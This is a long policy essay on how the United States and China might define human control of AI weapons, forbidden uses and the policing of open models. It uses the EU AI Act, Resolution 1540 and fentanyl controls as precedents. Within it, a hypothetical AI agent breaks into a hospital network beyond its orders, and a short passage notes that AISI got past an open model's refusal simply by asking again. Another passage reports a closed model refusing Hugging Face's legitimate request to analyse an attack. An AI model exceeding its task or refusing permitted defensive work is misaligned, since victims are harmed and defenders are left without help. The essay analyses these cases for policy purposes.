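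A ship's missile defence in automatic mode passes both tests more easily. Under the directive, this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it is exempt from senior review when it protects a crewed ship or base from a sudden attack. China would also find it acceptable, because the crew can switch it off. Chinese warships carry guns of this kind too, so a promise that banned them would deprive both navies of a defence they rely on.

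The last system is a targeting tool that combines drone video, intercepted calls and other data to suggest people or buildings to strike. An officer approves each suggestion after looking at it for a few seconds, and a pilot then drops the bomb. Under the American directive, the software can find, track and rank targets without making the weapon autonomous, as long as an operator selects them. China's definition does not cover the tool either, because a person intervenes every time.

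Yet this may be the system with the least human control of the three. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that governments should count targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because it now does much of the work of deciding what to strike. That would make the software subject to review, but it would not settle how long an officer must look at each target.

In a similar real case, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They put the system's error rate at about 10 percent. The Israeli military denied that it let software identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently.

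### Approving, stopping and setting the task

Specialists distinguish three degrees of control. In the closest, often called "human in the loop", the weapon attacks only after a person approves that particular attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With a human "out of the loop", a person sets the task, including details such as the area, duration and type of target, and the weapon then finds and attacks targets on its own.

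American doctrine may be moving from having humans approve AI actions to having humans supervise them. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets to describe future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The Pentagon can decide for itself which decisions are "critical", a word that, like "major" in Bessent's account of Shenzhen, is open to interpretation.

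The three degrees of control often can't be ranked from safest to most dangerous. A captain who sends out a weapon for one hour over an empty stretch of sea, to attack only warships, has thought about what it could hit and left little room for mistakes. An officer who approves two hundred targets in an hour has the closest form of control on paper, but may not have thought about any of them.

Supervision can fail in a similar way. To stop a wrong attack, the supervisor has to notice it, understand that it is wrong and act before the missile lands. He may have to do this after months of watching the system work correctly. If the whole engagement lasts ten seconds, he has little practical ability to intervene.

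Approval becomes a formality when the person has too little time, sees only what the machine shows, or expects blame for delaying an attack. Even without these pressures, people tend to accept a machine's advice. Psychologists call this automation bias.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias. Students performed a simulated flying task in which they had to watch gauges and respond when something went wrong. Half had a computer aid that warned them of problems and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

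When the aid failed to warn of a problem, students who relied on it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed the error.

If a targeting tool makes 200 suggestions in an hour and 10 percent are wrong, officers who accept wrong suggestions as often as those students did would approve 13 of the 20 bad targets. The real figure could be far from this, because the experiment used students, a simple task and a computer aid from the 1990s. Trained officers may check more carefully because they know that lives depend on the answer, or less carefully because they work under fire and have less reason to doubt modern systems, which are right more often.

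Training does not remove the problem. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew was in the loop throughout but had only moments to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

An army could test whether its officers catch false targets before approving them. Airports test their screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures and recording how many the screeners catch. Commanders could likewise mix known false targets into the queue during exercises, and remove an officer or slow the system down if too many got through. A promise that defined control by the results of such tests would be much more specific than one that asks for a human to be involved, though each government would be grading its own tests.

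### The summit in A Coruña

Governments have also discussed human control outside the UN, at a series of summits on military AI. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the summit's text, among them Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but the United States and China did not.

The text is not binding. Its 20 principles affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and proper training. Around 60 countries endorsed the text from each of the two earlier summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, while China endorsed only the one from The Hague.

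China's refusal continued its policy in Seoul, but the American refusal was a change from the Biden years, when Washington promoted such principles itself, including in the Political Declaration. At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the wider difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every government would gain from shared limits but fears that its rivals will ignore them.

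### Should the term stay vague?

The summits give some support to the case for leaving "human control" undefined. The A Coruña text was more concrete than the earlier ones, and about 25 fewer countries endorsed it. Part of that drop probably reflects American politics and tension between Washington and its allies rather than the wording. But the pattern was similar in Geneva, where the experts reached consensus only after cutting the specific requirements.

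Defenders of a vague term can also point out that the right amount of control differs between weapons. A rule strict enough for strikes on apartment buildings would leave a ship unable to defend itself against missiles. The laws of war rely on similarly vague words, such as "feasible" and "excessive", and armies, courts and military lawyers have made their meaning more precise over time. A government that accepts "human control" in general also accepts that others may question it about particular weapons.

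That argument depends on somebody doing the questioning. Courts and lawyers can examine a bombed building, but no outsider can see how long an officer looked at a screen. If a term stays vague and nobody can observe how governments apply it, each government can claim to comply whatever it does. The United States and China could both promise to keep autonomous weapons under human control and, by their own definitions, continue using all three systems described above.

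A vague term can also do harm in a crisis. If Washington thinks Beijing has promised that a person will approve each attack, but Beijing thinks it has promised only a way to switch the weapon off, the Americans could mistake a Chinese ship's automatic response for a deliberate decision. They would have been safer with no promise, because they would have assumed nothing about how the ship worked.

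The two governments could keep the general phrase and agree on how it applies to a few cases. They already seem to agree that automatic missile defence is permissible, and that nobody should use a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and cannot be stopped. Neither side would have to give anything up to put those two answers in writing. The targeting tool would be the hard case and the most useful one to discuss, because both armed forces want such tools and neither government's definition restricts them.

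## Writing a list of forbidden uses: the EU AI Act and developers' own terms

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists forbidden uses of AI and sets heavy fines for violations. Many AI developers publish their own lists. These texts show that lawyers can define a forbidden use fairly precisely, even for a general-purpose model. But the EU left military uses off its list. Two American developers tried to limit what armed forces did with their models. Meta could not enforce its limit, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer.

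### Two bans taken apart

Article 5 of the Act contains the list. It has applied since February 2025 and at first contained eight bans, covering practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour and collecting images of faces from the internet for recognition databases. Most of the bans forbid putting a system on the EU market, supplying it for its first use, and using it. The Act calls the organisation that develops and supplies a system the provider, and the one that uses it the deployer.

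The ban on harmful manipulation and the ban on reading emotions at work differ in almost every element, as the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu shows:

| Element | Harmful manipulation | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Provider or deployer | Provider or deployer |
| Act | Using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Inferring a person's emotions |
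| Place | Anywhere | Workplaces and educational institutions |
| Purpose or effect | Either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour, so that someone makes a decision they would not have made | None required |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None required |
| Exceptions | None listed | Medical or safety reasons |

The manipulation ban has so many conditions because persuasion is legal. Advertisers and doctors both try to change people's decisions. A regulator therefore has to prove the technique, the distorted decision and the harm. The words "objective, or the effect" make this easier, because the regulator doesn't have to prove the company's intent if it can show what the system did.

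That wording matters for chatbots, which may manipulate people without anyone having told them to. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a general-purpose chatbot that itself uses deceptive techniques. The Commission expects the chatbot's provider to prevent this, even though the word "purposefully" might seem to exempt the provider.

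The ban on emotion recognition applies even when there is no harm or bad motive. An employer who uses a camera to find out which of his staff are unhappy breaks it even if he wants to help them. A ban on a named act in a named place is easier to apply, but it can produce odd results. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act’s prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. These include keystrokes, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. So an employer may not use software that judges a worker's mood from how she types, but apparently may use software that judges it from what she writes, even though her words could well reveal more.

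### Sorting the doubtful cases

The Commission's guidelines run to about 135 pages and are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They explain the Act largely through examples. A company may study manipulative techniques in its laboratory, because the Act exempts research on systems not yet on the market. A city that tests face recognition on volunteers during a carnival must normally comply with the Act, because the test takes place in the real world. Someone with a face-recognition camera at their front door has no duties as a deployer, because the Act exempts personal use, but a freelance journalist who uses the same software for work does. Criminals cannot claim the personal-use exemption, even if they make no money.

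The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything people will do with it, so the guidelines count any misuse as "use", whether or not it was foreseeable. An employer who uses such a model to read his workers' emotions has broken the law even if the developer's terms prohibited that use.

Developers also have duties, which depend on what they can see and control. The European Commission expects them to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to exclude forbidden uses in their terms. It accepts that a developer may not know whether a customer is running its model in an office or a clinic. A developer that learns of misuse has to act. One that runs the model on its own platform is more likely to learn of it than the publisher of an open-weight model, who will seldom find out.

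The United States and China could use worked examples like these to agree on what "human control" covers. The EU has a court to decide cases that the examples don't cover, but the two governments would have to resolve those cases between themselves.

### Who is bound when the model is open

The Act exempts many AI systems that developers release under free and open-source licences, but the exemption does not cover the practices in Article 5. Offering a free download can count as putting a system on the market, provided the developer does so in the course of business. An open licence would therefore not protect a company that published a system for reading employees' emotions, and an employer who downloaded it would also be liable.

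The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. According to the guidelines, this exemption depends on the purpose rather than on who does the work, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. A company that sells the same face-recognition system to police and intelligence agencies must make it comply with the Act, but the intelligence agencies may still use it in ways the Act forbids for police.

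The list also has little effect outside Europe. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. Article 5 therefore does not cover most of what the United States and China have discussed, and is more useful to them as an example of drafting.

### The bans of December 2026

In July 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5, on generating sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on generating child sexual abuse material. They have applied since 2 December. The immediate cause was the chatbot Grok, which had briefly let users of the social network X make sexualised pictures of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

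The new text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets different tests for developers and users. A user breaks the law only by using a system "for the purpose of" making such material, so making it by accident is not a violation. A developer breaks the law if making the material is the system's intended purpose or if, even without that purpose, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

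While legislators were negotiating, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source developers who take sensible precautions should not be liable for what others do with their models. The final text is largely consistent with this position. Under its rules, the assessment of a developer's response to misuse depends partly on how the developer released the system, with open-source release given as an example. The text also covers only outcomes that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification", but does not specify whether a few minutes of fine-tuning counts as significant. If it does, an open model complies as long as the unmodified version refuses; otherwise, few publishers of open image generators could comply.

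Enforcement has barely begun. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under another law, the Digital Services Act. Violators of the new bans risk fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, but there is no sign yet that anyone has paid one. A German think tank cited by UA.News found that Europeans could still reach nine of the ten most popular "undressing" sites that day. More than a year after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators meant to enforce the AI Act.

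One day is too short to judge a ban. It is more worrying that regulators are missing even though the EU has courts, police and power over companies that want to sell to its 450 million people. An agreement between rival governments would have none of these.

### Meta's terms and ChatBIT

Developers' own terms cover some of the military uses that the EU left out. Meta's terms, for example, prohibited military use of its open-weight Llama models. But in June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had built on Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had added their own parameters so that the chatbot could gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions, according to a November 2024 Reuters report carried by the Taipei Times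 (2024).

Meta could do very little about this. Its licence allowed Meta to end the researchers' right to use Llama and demand that they delete it, but Meta had no way to make them comply. A lawsuit would probably have required a Chinese court to act against the army's academy. Reuters asked William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, whether the United States could keep China away from its AI. He said he did not see how, according to the version of the Reuters report that Profit published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

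The ChatBIT case is weaker evidence of military use than some headlines suggested. Reuters wrote of "potential" applications, and a research paper does not show that any Chinese unit relied on the tool. But outsiders learned of ChatBIT only because its makers published their work, and a unit that relied on such a tool would have good reason not to publish anything about it.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security could use Llama. Its ban on military use now applied only to users it had not approved. A company can write such a rule for its customers, but two governments could hardly agree on one that exempted only one side's army.

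### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike Meta, Anthropic kept its model's weights and built restrictions into the model itself. According to Anthropic's court filing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

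The negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which also began removing Claude from its own systems. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

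Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down, finding that the government had punished the company for criticising it and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract.

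The Pentagon argues that a commander cannot depend on a tool whose maker may block a lawful operation. Anthropic argues that it said openly what it would not supply, and that Congress wrote the law against hostile foreign suppliers rather than frank domestic ones. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, also thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

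Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the rehearing, because the full court has overturned three similar rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Judge Lin's ruling on the other designation remains in force.

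Unlike Meta, Anthropic could enforce its two limits because it controlled access to its model, but they applied only to Claude. The Pentagon can buy from another company or run an open-weight model whose publisher cannot refuse. A developer's terms therefore cannot replace a promise by the government itself. The dispute also does not show that Washington would reject the same two limits in an agreement with Beijing, since the Pentagon objected to a supplier imposing them.

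### Choices for two governments

Negotiators would first have to decide whether to forbid a broad purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or a named act. A ban on a purpose covers new methods, but investigators could rarely prove purpose under the 2015 agreement on hacking. The EU's ban on emotion recognition avoids this problem because a regulator has to prove only what the software did and where. Two governments without a shared court or inspectors would do better with named acts, even though a list will miss some harmful ones.

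The two governments would also have to choose whether to define a forbidden use by its intent or its effects. The victim of an attack can see its effects but not the evidence of intent, which is in the attacker's files. But a rule based only on effects would treat every accident as a breach, so a government that did not fully trust its own AI agents might refuse to sign. The EU's December bans offer a middle course because they depend on whether the outcome was foreseeable and whether the developer took precautions.

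A closed list of forbidden acts is clear but goes out of date. The EU's governments proposed their version of the new bans in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the bans began to apply nine months later. That is fast for legislation, and EDRi thinks it was too fast. A general clause against "other uses that cause comparable harm" would save the United States and China from renegotiating the list, but each side could accuse the other of almost anything. A short closed list with a fixed yearly review, like the yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, seems safer.

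### A sample clause and three hard cases

A clause on attacks against hospitals and power grids might read:

> (1) No agency of either Party, and no one acting on its instructions, shall enter or disrupt a computer network that runs a hospital or a public power grid in the other Party's territory without the network owner's permission. This applies whatever the purpose, and whether or not an AI system takes part. (2) A Party also breaches this article if one of its agencies gives an AI system a task that could foreseeably lead it into such a network without taking reasonable precautions against this. (3) A Party that learns that its AI system has entered such a network shall stop the system, inform the other Party within 24 hours and hand over the system's records of the entry.

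The clause also covers attacks made without AI, because the victim often could not prove that AI was used, and a narrower rule would let the attacker blame a human hacker. Security testing remains legal when the system's owner permits it. The clause does not cover private hackers acting on their own, which would require a separate promise to police them.

In the first case, an American power company discovers that a Chinese military unit has used an AI agent to explore its network. The agent has copied manuals but damaged nothing. This is a breach because Paragraph 1 forbids entry for any purpose. If it banned only "attacks", Beijing could call this ordinary spying. Getting either government to sign would be difficult. The United States has accused China of hiding in the networks of American utilities in order to damage them in a war, and American commanders presumably want similar options.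 A ban on disruption alone would be easier to accept, but the power company could then complain only after its service had been disrupted.

The second case is a wartime attack on a public grid that powers a radar station. The laws of war sometimes allow attacks on a power supply that serves the enemy's forces, but the sample clause does not. Commanders would probably ignore the clause, as they ignored the submarine rules. An exception for military targets would leave little of the ban, because so many bases use public electricity. The negotiators could ban attacks on grids only in peacetime and attacks on hospitals at all times, since hospitals already have special protection in war and an army gains little by attacking them. Even then, the first strike of a war might be against a grid, and the attacker would claim that peace had already ended.

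In the third case, an American cyber unit tells an agent to steal designs from a Chinese missile manufacturer, which the clause permits. The agent finds that the manufacturer and a hospital use the same IT contractor, breaks in through the hospital's network and crashes its appointment system. Nobody ordered this, so Washington could argue that paragraph 1 does not apply. Under paragraph 2, the question is whether the unit should have foreseen this route and what it did to prevent it. For example, it could have given the agent a list of forbidden networks or required an officer's approval before the agent entered a new one.

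Beijing could not see those precautions from the evidence at the hospital. Paragraph 3 would require the unit to hand over its records, but they would also reveal the operation against the missile manufacturer, so Washington would be tempted to say nothing and let Beijing blame criminals. A further sentence could require a government to prove its precautions once the other side had traced an agent to one of its agencies, but that would help only if Beijing could trace the agent. Paragraph 2 could still help by giving the unit's lawyers a reason to ask for the list of forbidden networks before anyone started the agent.

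## Stopping private misuse: Resolution 1540 and its limits for open models

An agreement between the United States and China would not bind a criminal with a downloaded model, so the two governments can only promise each other to police such people. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has placed a similar duty on every UN member for weapons of mass destruction, requiring governments to guard dangerous materials and punish people who misuse them. Governments could punish misuse of AI in much the same way, but they cannot guard a model file that thousands of people already have.

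### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 a few months after the exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose network had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties dealt mainly with states and left private dealers to national law, which was weak in many countries. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds all UN members, including those that had no vote on it.

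*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids states from supporting non-state actors that try to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against anyone who makes, acquires, possesses or uses these weapons, and the laws must cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. States must control related materials by accounting for them, protecting them, policing borders and licensing exports. The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", so governments have much room to decide what is enough.

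Someone who used a chatbot to help make a nerve agent would already be breaking any law that meets this standard. The resolution is less clear on whether governments must control the chatbot itself. Its controls apply to "related materials", which include technology that could help produce these weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers the technology or a country has put it on its own control list. A government could therefore bring an AI model under the resolution by listing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the American export control list. It exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

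In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable and Mythos. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use until the government lifted the restriction on it. Anthropic could do this only because it had not published the model's weights.

The resolution also covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't apply to a gang that uses an open model to shut down a hospital's computers. The United Arab Emirates argued in the Security Council that the risk of terrorists using AI to develop the weapons it covers makes the resolution more important, according to a statement published by the UAE Mission to the UN.

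### What the reviews found

A committee of the Council's members collects states' reports on what they have done, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose sanctions. By March 2024, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2024), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council. The number was still 185 two years later. A first report shows which laws a government says it has, but the government might not be enforcing them.

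The committee's last full review, published in November 2022, found that states had generally tightened their controls, but that some still lacked money, technical expertise or the necessary laws. The next review is due by December 2027. Progress has been slow even on basic legislation. Only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, have passed national export control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The committee adopted its first technical guide to export controls more than twenty years after the Council made such controls compulsory.

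Politics has weakened the committee too. It is supposed to have nine experts, but it had three in 2023 and six in March 2026, when it also had no chair. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) describes a long dispute in which Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly and the United States wants to give them more freedom. In November 2025 the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

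It is hard to tell how many attacks the resolution has prevented, because terrorists rarely reveal that they tried and failed to find a supplier. It did not stop Islamic State from making and using mustard gas in parts of Iraq and Syria where neither government could enforce the law. A duty to police private people works only where the government has the means to enforce it, and the same would be true of a duty concerning AI.

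### Due diligence and the UN norm on cyberattacks

Under an older and broader rule of international law, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. This rule could apply to hacking. The International Court of Justice relied on it after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

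Lawyers call the resulting standard "due diligence". A government has to act once it knows about the harm or, on a stricter view, once it should have known. How much it must do depends on its capacity, so the United States must do more than a poor country with a handful of cybercrime officers. A government must take reasonable steps, but it does not have to succeed. The International Court of Justice took this approach in 2007, when it found that Serbia had failed to use its influence to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica.

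Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that states already have duties of this kind to prevent harm from AI. Governments have been more cautious about hacking. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that "States should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology. *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), from the UN research institute UNIDIR, traces this norm to the due diligence principle but describes it as voluntary. According to a government submission in the Cyber Policy Portal, the General Assembly endorsed it by consensus as one of eleven non-binding norms.

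Estonia's official position shows how much weaker the norm is than a ban. States "must not use proxies" to commit wrongful acts, but only "should seek to ensure" that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts, as quoted in *National position of Estonia (2021)* (2021), a page from CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre. According to a later consensus report from the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2021), a state should take feasible steps when another state notifies it of an attack, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. The reports from a further round of talks, held from 2021 to 2025, left out the proposals that failed to win consensus (Kastelic, 2026, *Rules, Norms and Principles*).

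This standard is hard to apply to open models because it depends on what a government knows. Every government knows in general that somebody will misuse a published model. If that were enough to trigger the duty, any country with an open-weight developer would be under suspicion all the time. If the government has to know about a particular attack, it will usually learn of it only from the victim. The standard is therefore most useful after a complaint. If Washington tells Beijing that a server in Shanghai is attacking an American hospital, Beijing can no longer claim ignorance and has to investigate or explain why it won't.

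The norm is also limited by territory. If a man in Brazil uses a Chinese model on a rented Dutch server to attack a company in Ohio, the norm calls for action by Brazil and the Netherlands. It is much less clear that it requires anything of China, because publishing a model is not in itself a wrongful act.

### How much open models help attackers

The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking. AISI, which in July 2026 estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, tested open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. One network represents a company with about 20 computers, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, at an estimated $46 per attempt. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse but cost only $1.19 per attempt.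 When it refused one of the short tasks, AISI got past the refusal by asking again.

The simulated network had no security staff defending it, so the test probably makes attacks look easier than they are. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. In the later joint British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without objecting, according to The Decoder.

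In biology, the best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

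The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut success to a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI were still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. An analysis the researchers added afterwards estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

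All these models were closed, but open models trail closed ones by months, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a beginner could have got from an open model around the end of 2025. It is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and to what a trained biologist could do with any of these models.

Most documented cases of private misuse do not involve the weapons that Resolution 1540 covers. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, an image model with published weights, to make thousands of sexual images of children. Police found him through Instagram rather than through the model. Prosecutors say he sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported his account. In 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. Prosecutors appealed the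 dismissal.

### Measures that act on the model

Governments could require hosting sites to remove models that fail a safety test, remove versions that somebody has stripped of safeguards, and record who downloads the most capable models. Delivery companies already do something similar. DHL, for example, screens its shipments and customers against sanctions lists, according to UNODA. But a parcel has to pass through a depot, while people can copy a model from each other without using a hosting site. China blocks Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies' models account for 41 percent of the downloads from it, as Loke and Casper report in The Wire China. Duties on hosting sites would mostly affect people who aren't motivated enough to look elsewhere.

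Cloud providers are a better place to intervene, because the strongest open models need more chips than most criminals own. Luo (2026) points out that these companies can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access. A state would meet its due diligence duty by regulating them, though Luo does not claim that international law binds the companies themselves. The rules would be stricter where the possible harm is worse or the provider knows more and has more control.

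The rules would reduce privacy. Many businesses choose open models so that nobody else sees their data, and they might object to a cloud provider inspecting their work. Checking customers' identities would intrude less than inspecting their work, though criminals can use stolen identities. The rules would also not cover smaller models on people's own computers, or models on servers in countries that had not adopted the rules.

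### Measures that act on everything else an attacker needs

An attacker needs more than an AI model. Someone building a virus also needs genetic material and a laboratory, and a hacker needs a target with a weakness. Measures aimed at these other requirements work whichever model the attacker has, and also work against attackers who use no AI.

DNA synthesis is the clearest example. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is, but these checks are uneven. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Both the United States and China have large suppliers, so a joint promise to make screening compulsory would cover much of the world market.

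Such a promise should also require suppliers to report suspicious orders. Suppose every supplier caught nine dangerous orders out of ten. If refusals had no consequences, a persistent buyer would need ten attempts on average to succeed. If each refusal led to a police visit, he would have only a one in ten chance of succeeding before the police visited him.

Criminal law targets the person who misuses a model. Most countries already outlaw hacking, and they could add heavier sentences for attacks that use AI, though these would deter few people who expect never to be caught. Catching them depends on help from other countries, because a hacker's trail often crosses several borders. Cloud companies may also delete their logs before a formal request arrives. The United States belongs to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which China has not joined. China signed a new UN cybercrime convention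 in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign it then. The two countries have had a general agreement on legal assistance since 2000. They could add a rule that logs must be preserved within a day of a request, and decide later whether to hand them over.

Repairing software faster protects the targets of misuse. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a flaw repaired within those months is useless to whoever downloads the next open model. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for this purpose through Project Glasswing. The programme has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that it includes no Chinese institutions. Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed American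 model to analyse the attack, but the model treated the request as hacking and refused, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

Washington and Beijing could promise to warn each other about serious flaws in widely used software. But both have reasons to keep some flaws secret, because their intelligence agencies use them to break into computers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required software companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours. Each side would suspect the other of holding back the most valuable flaws. A promise limited to hospital equipment or water systems would require their agencies to give up less.

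### Fentanyl: a promise to police that China kept

China has already made the United States a promise to police private conduct. In December 2018 Xi told Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs. Fentanyl is an opioid that can kill at a dose of about two milligrams. China had been banning these drugs one at a time, and chemists had responded by slightly altering the molecule. From 1 May 2019 Chinese law covered the whole class, including versions that nobody had made yet. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States soon fell to almost nothing.

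China broadly kept its promise, but the promise did not cover precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and the trade moved to them. Chinese firms sold precursors to Mexican cartels, which made fentanyl and smuggled it into the United States. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, continued to rise, from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. Many precursors also have legitimate uses, and producers could switch to a new one when a government restricted the old one.

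The cooperation also depended on the wider relationship between the two countries. China stopped working with American drug officials in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China resumed the work after the Woodside summit and controlled three more precursors in 2024. In early 2025 Trump imposed a tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, then doubled it to 20 percent. He halved it after meeting Xi in South Korea that October, and in November China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs, so Washington lost that means of pressure.

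Deaths had already fallen to about 48,000 in 2024, before most of these steps. Some drug researchers suspect that they fell because precursors had become scarcer. Others think that naloxone, which reverses overdoses, or a drop in the number of users mattered more.

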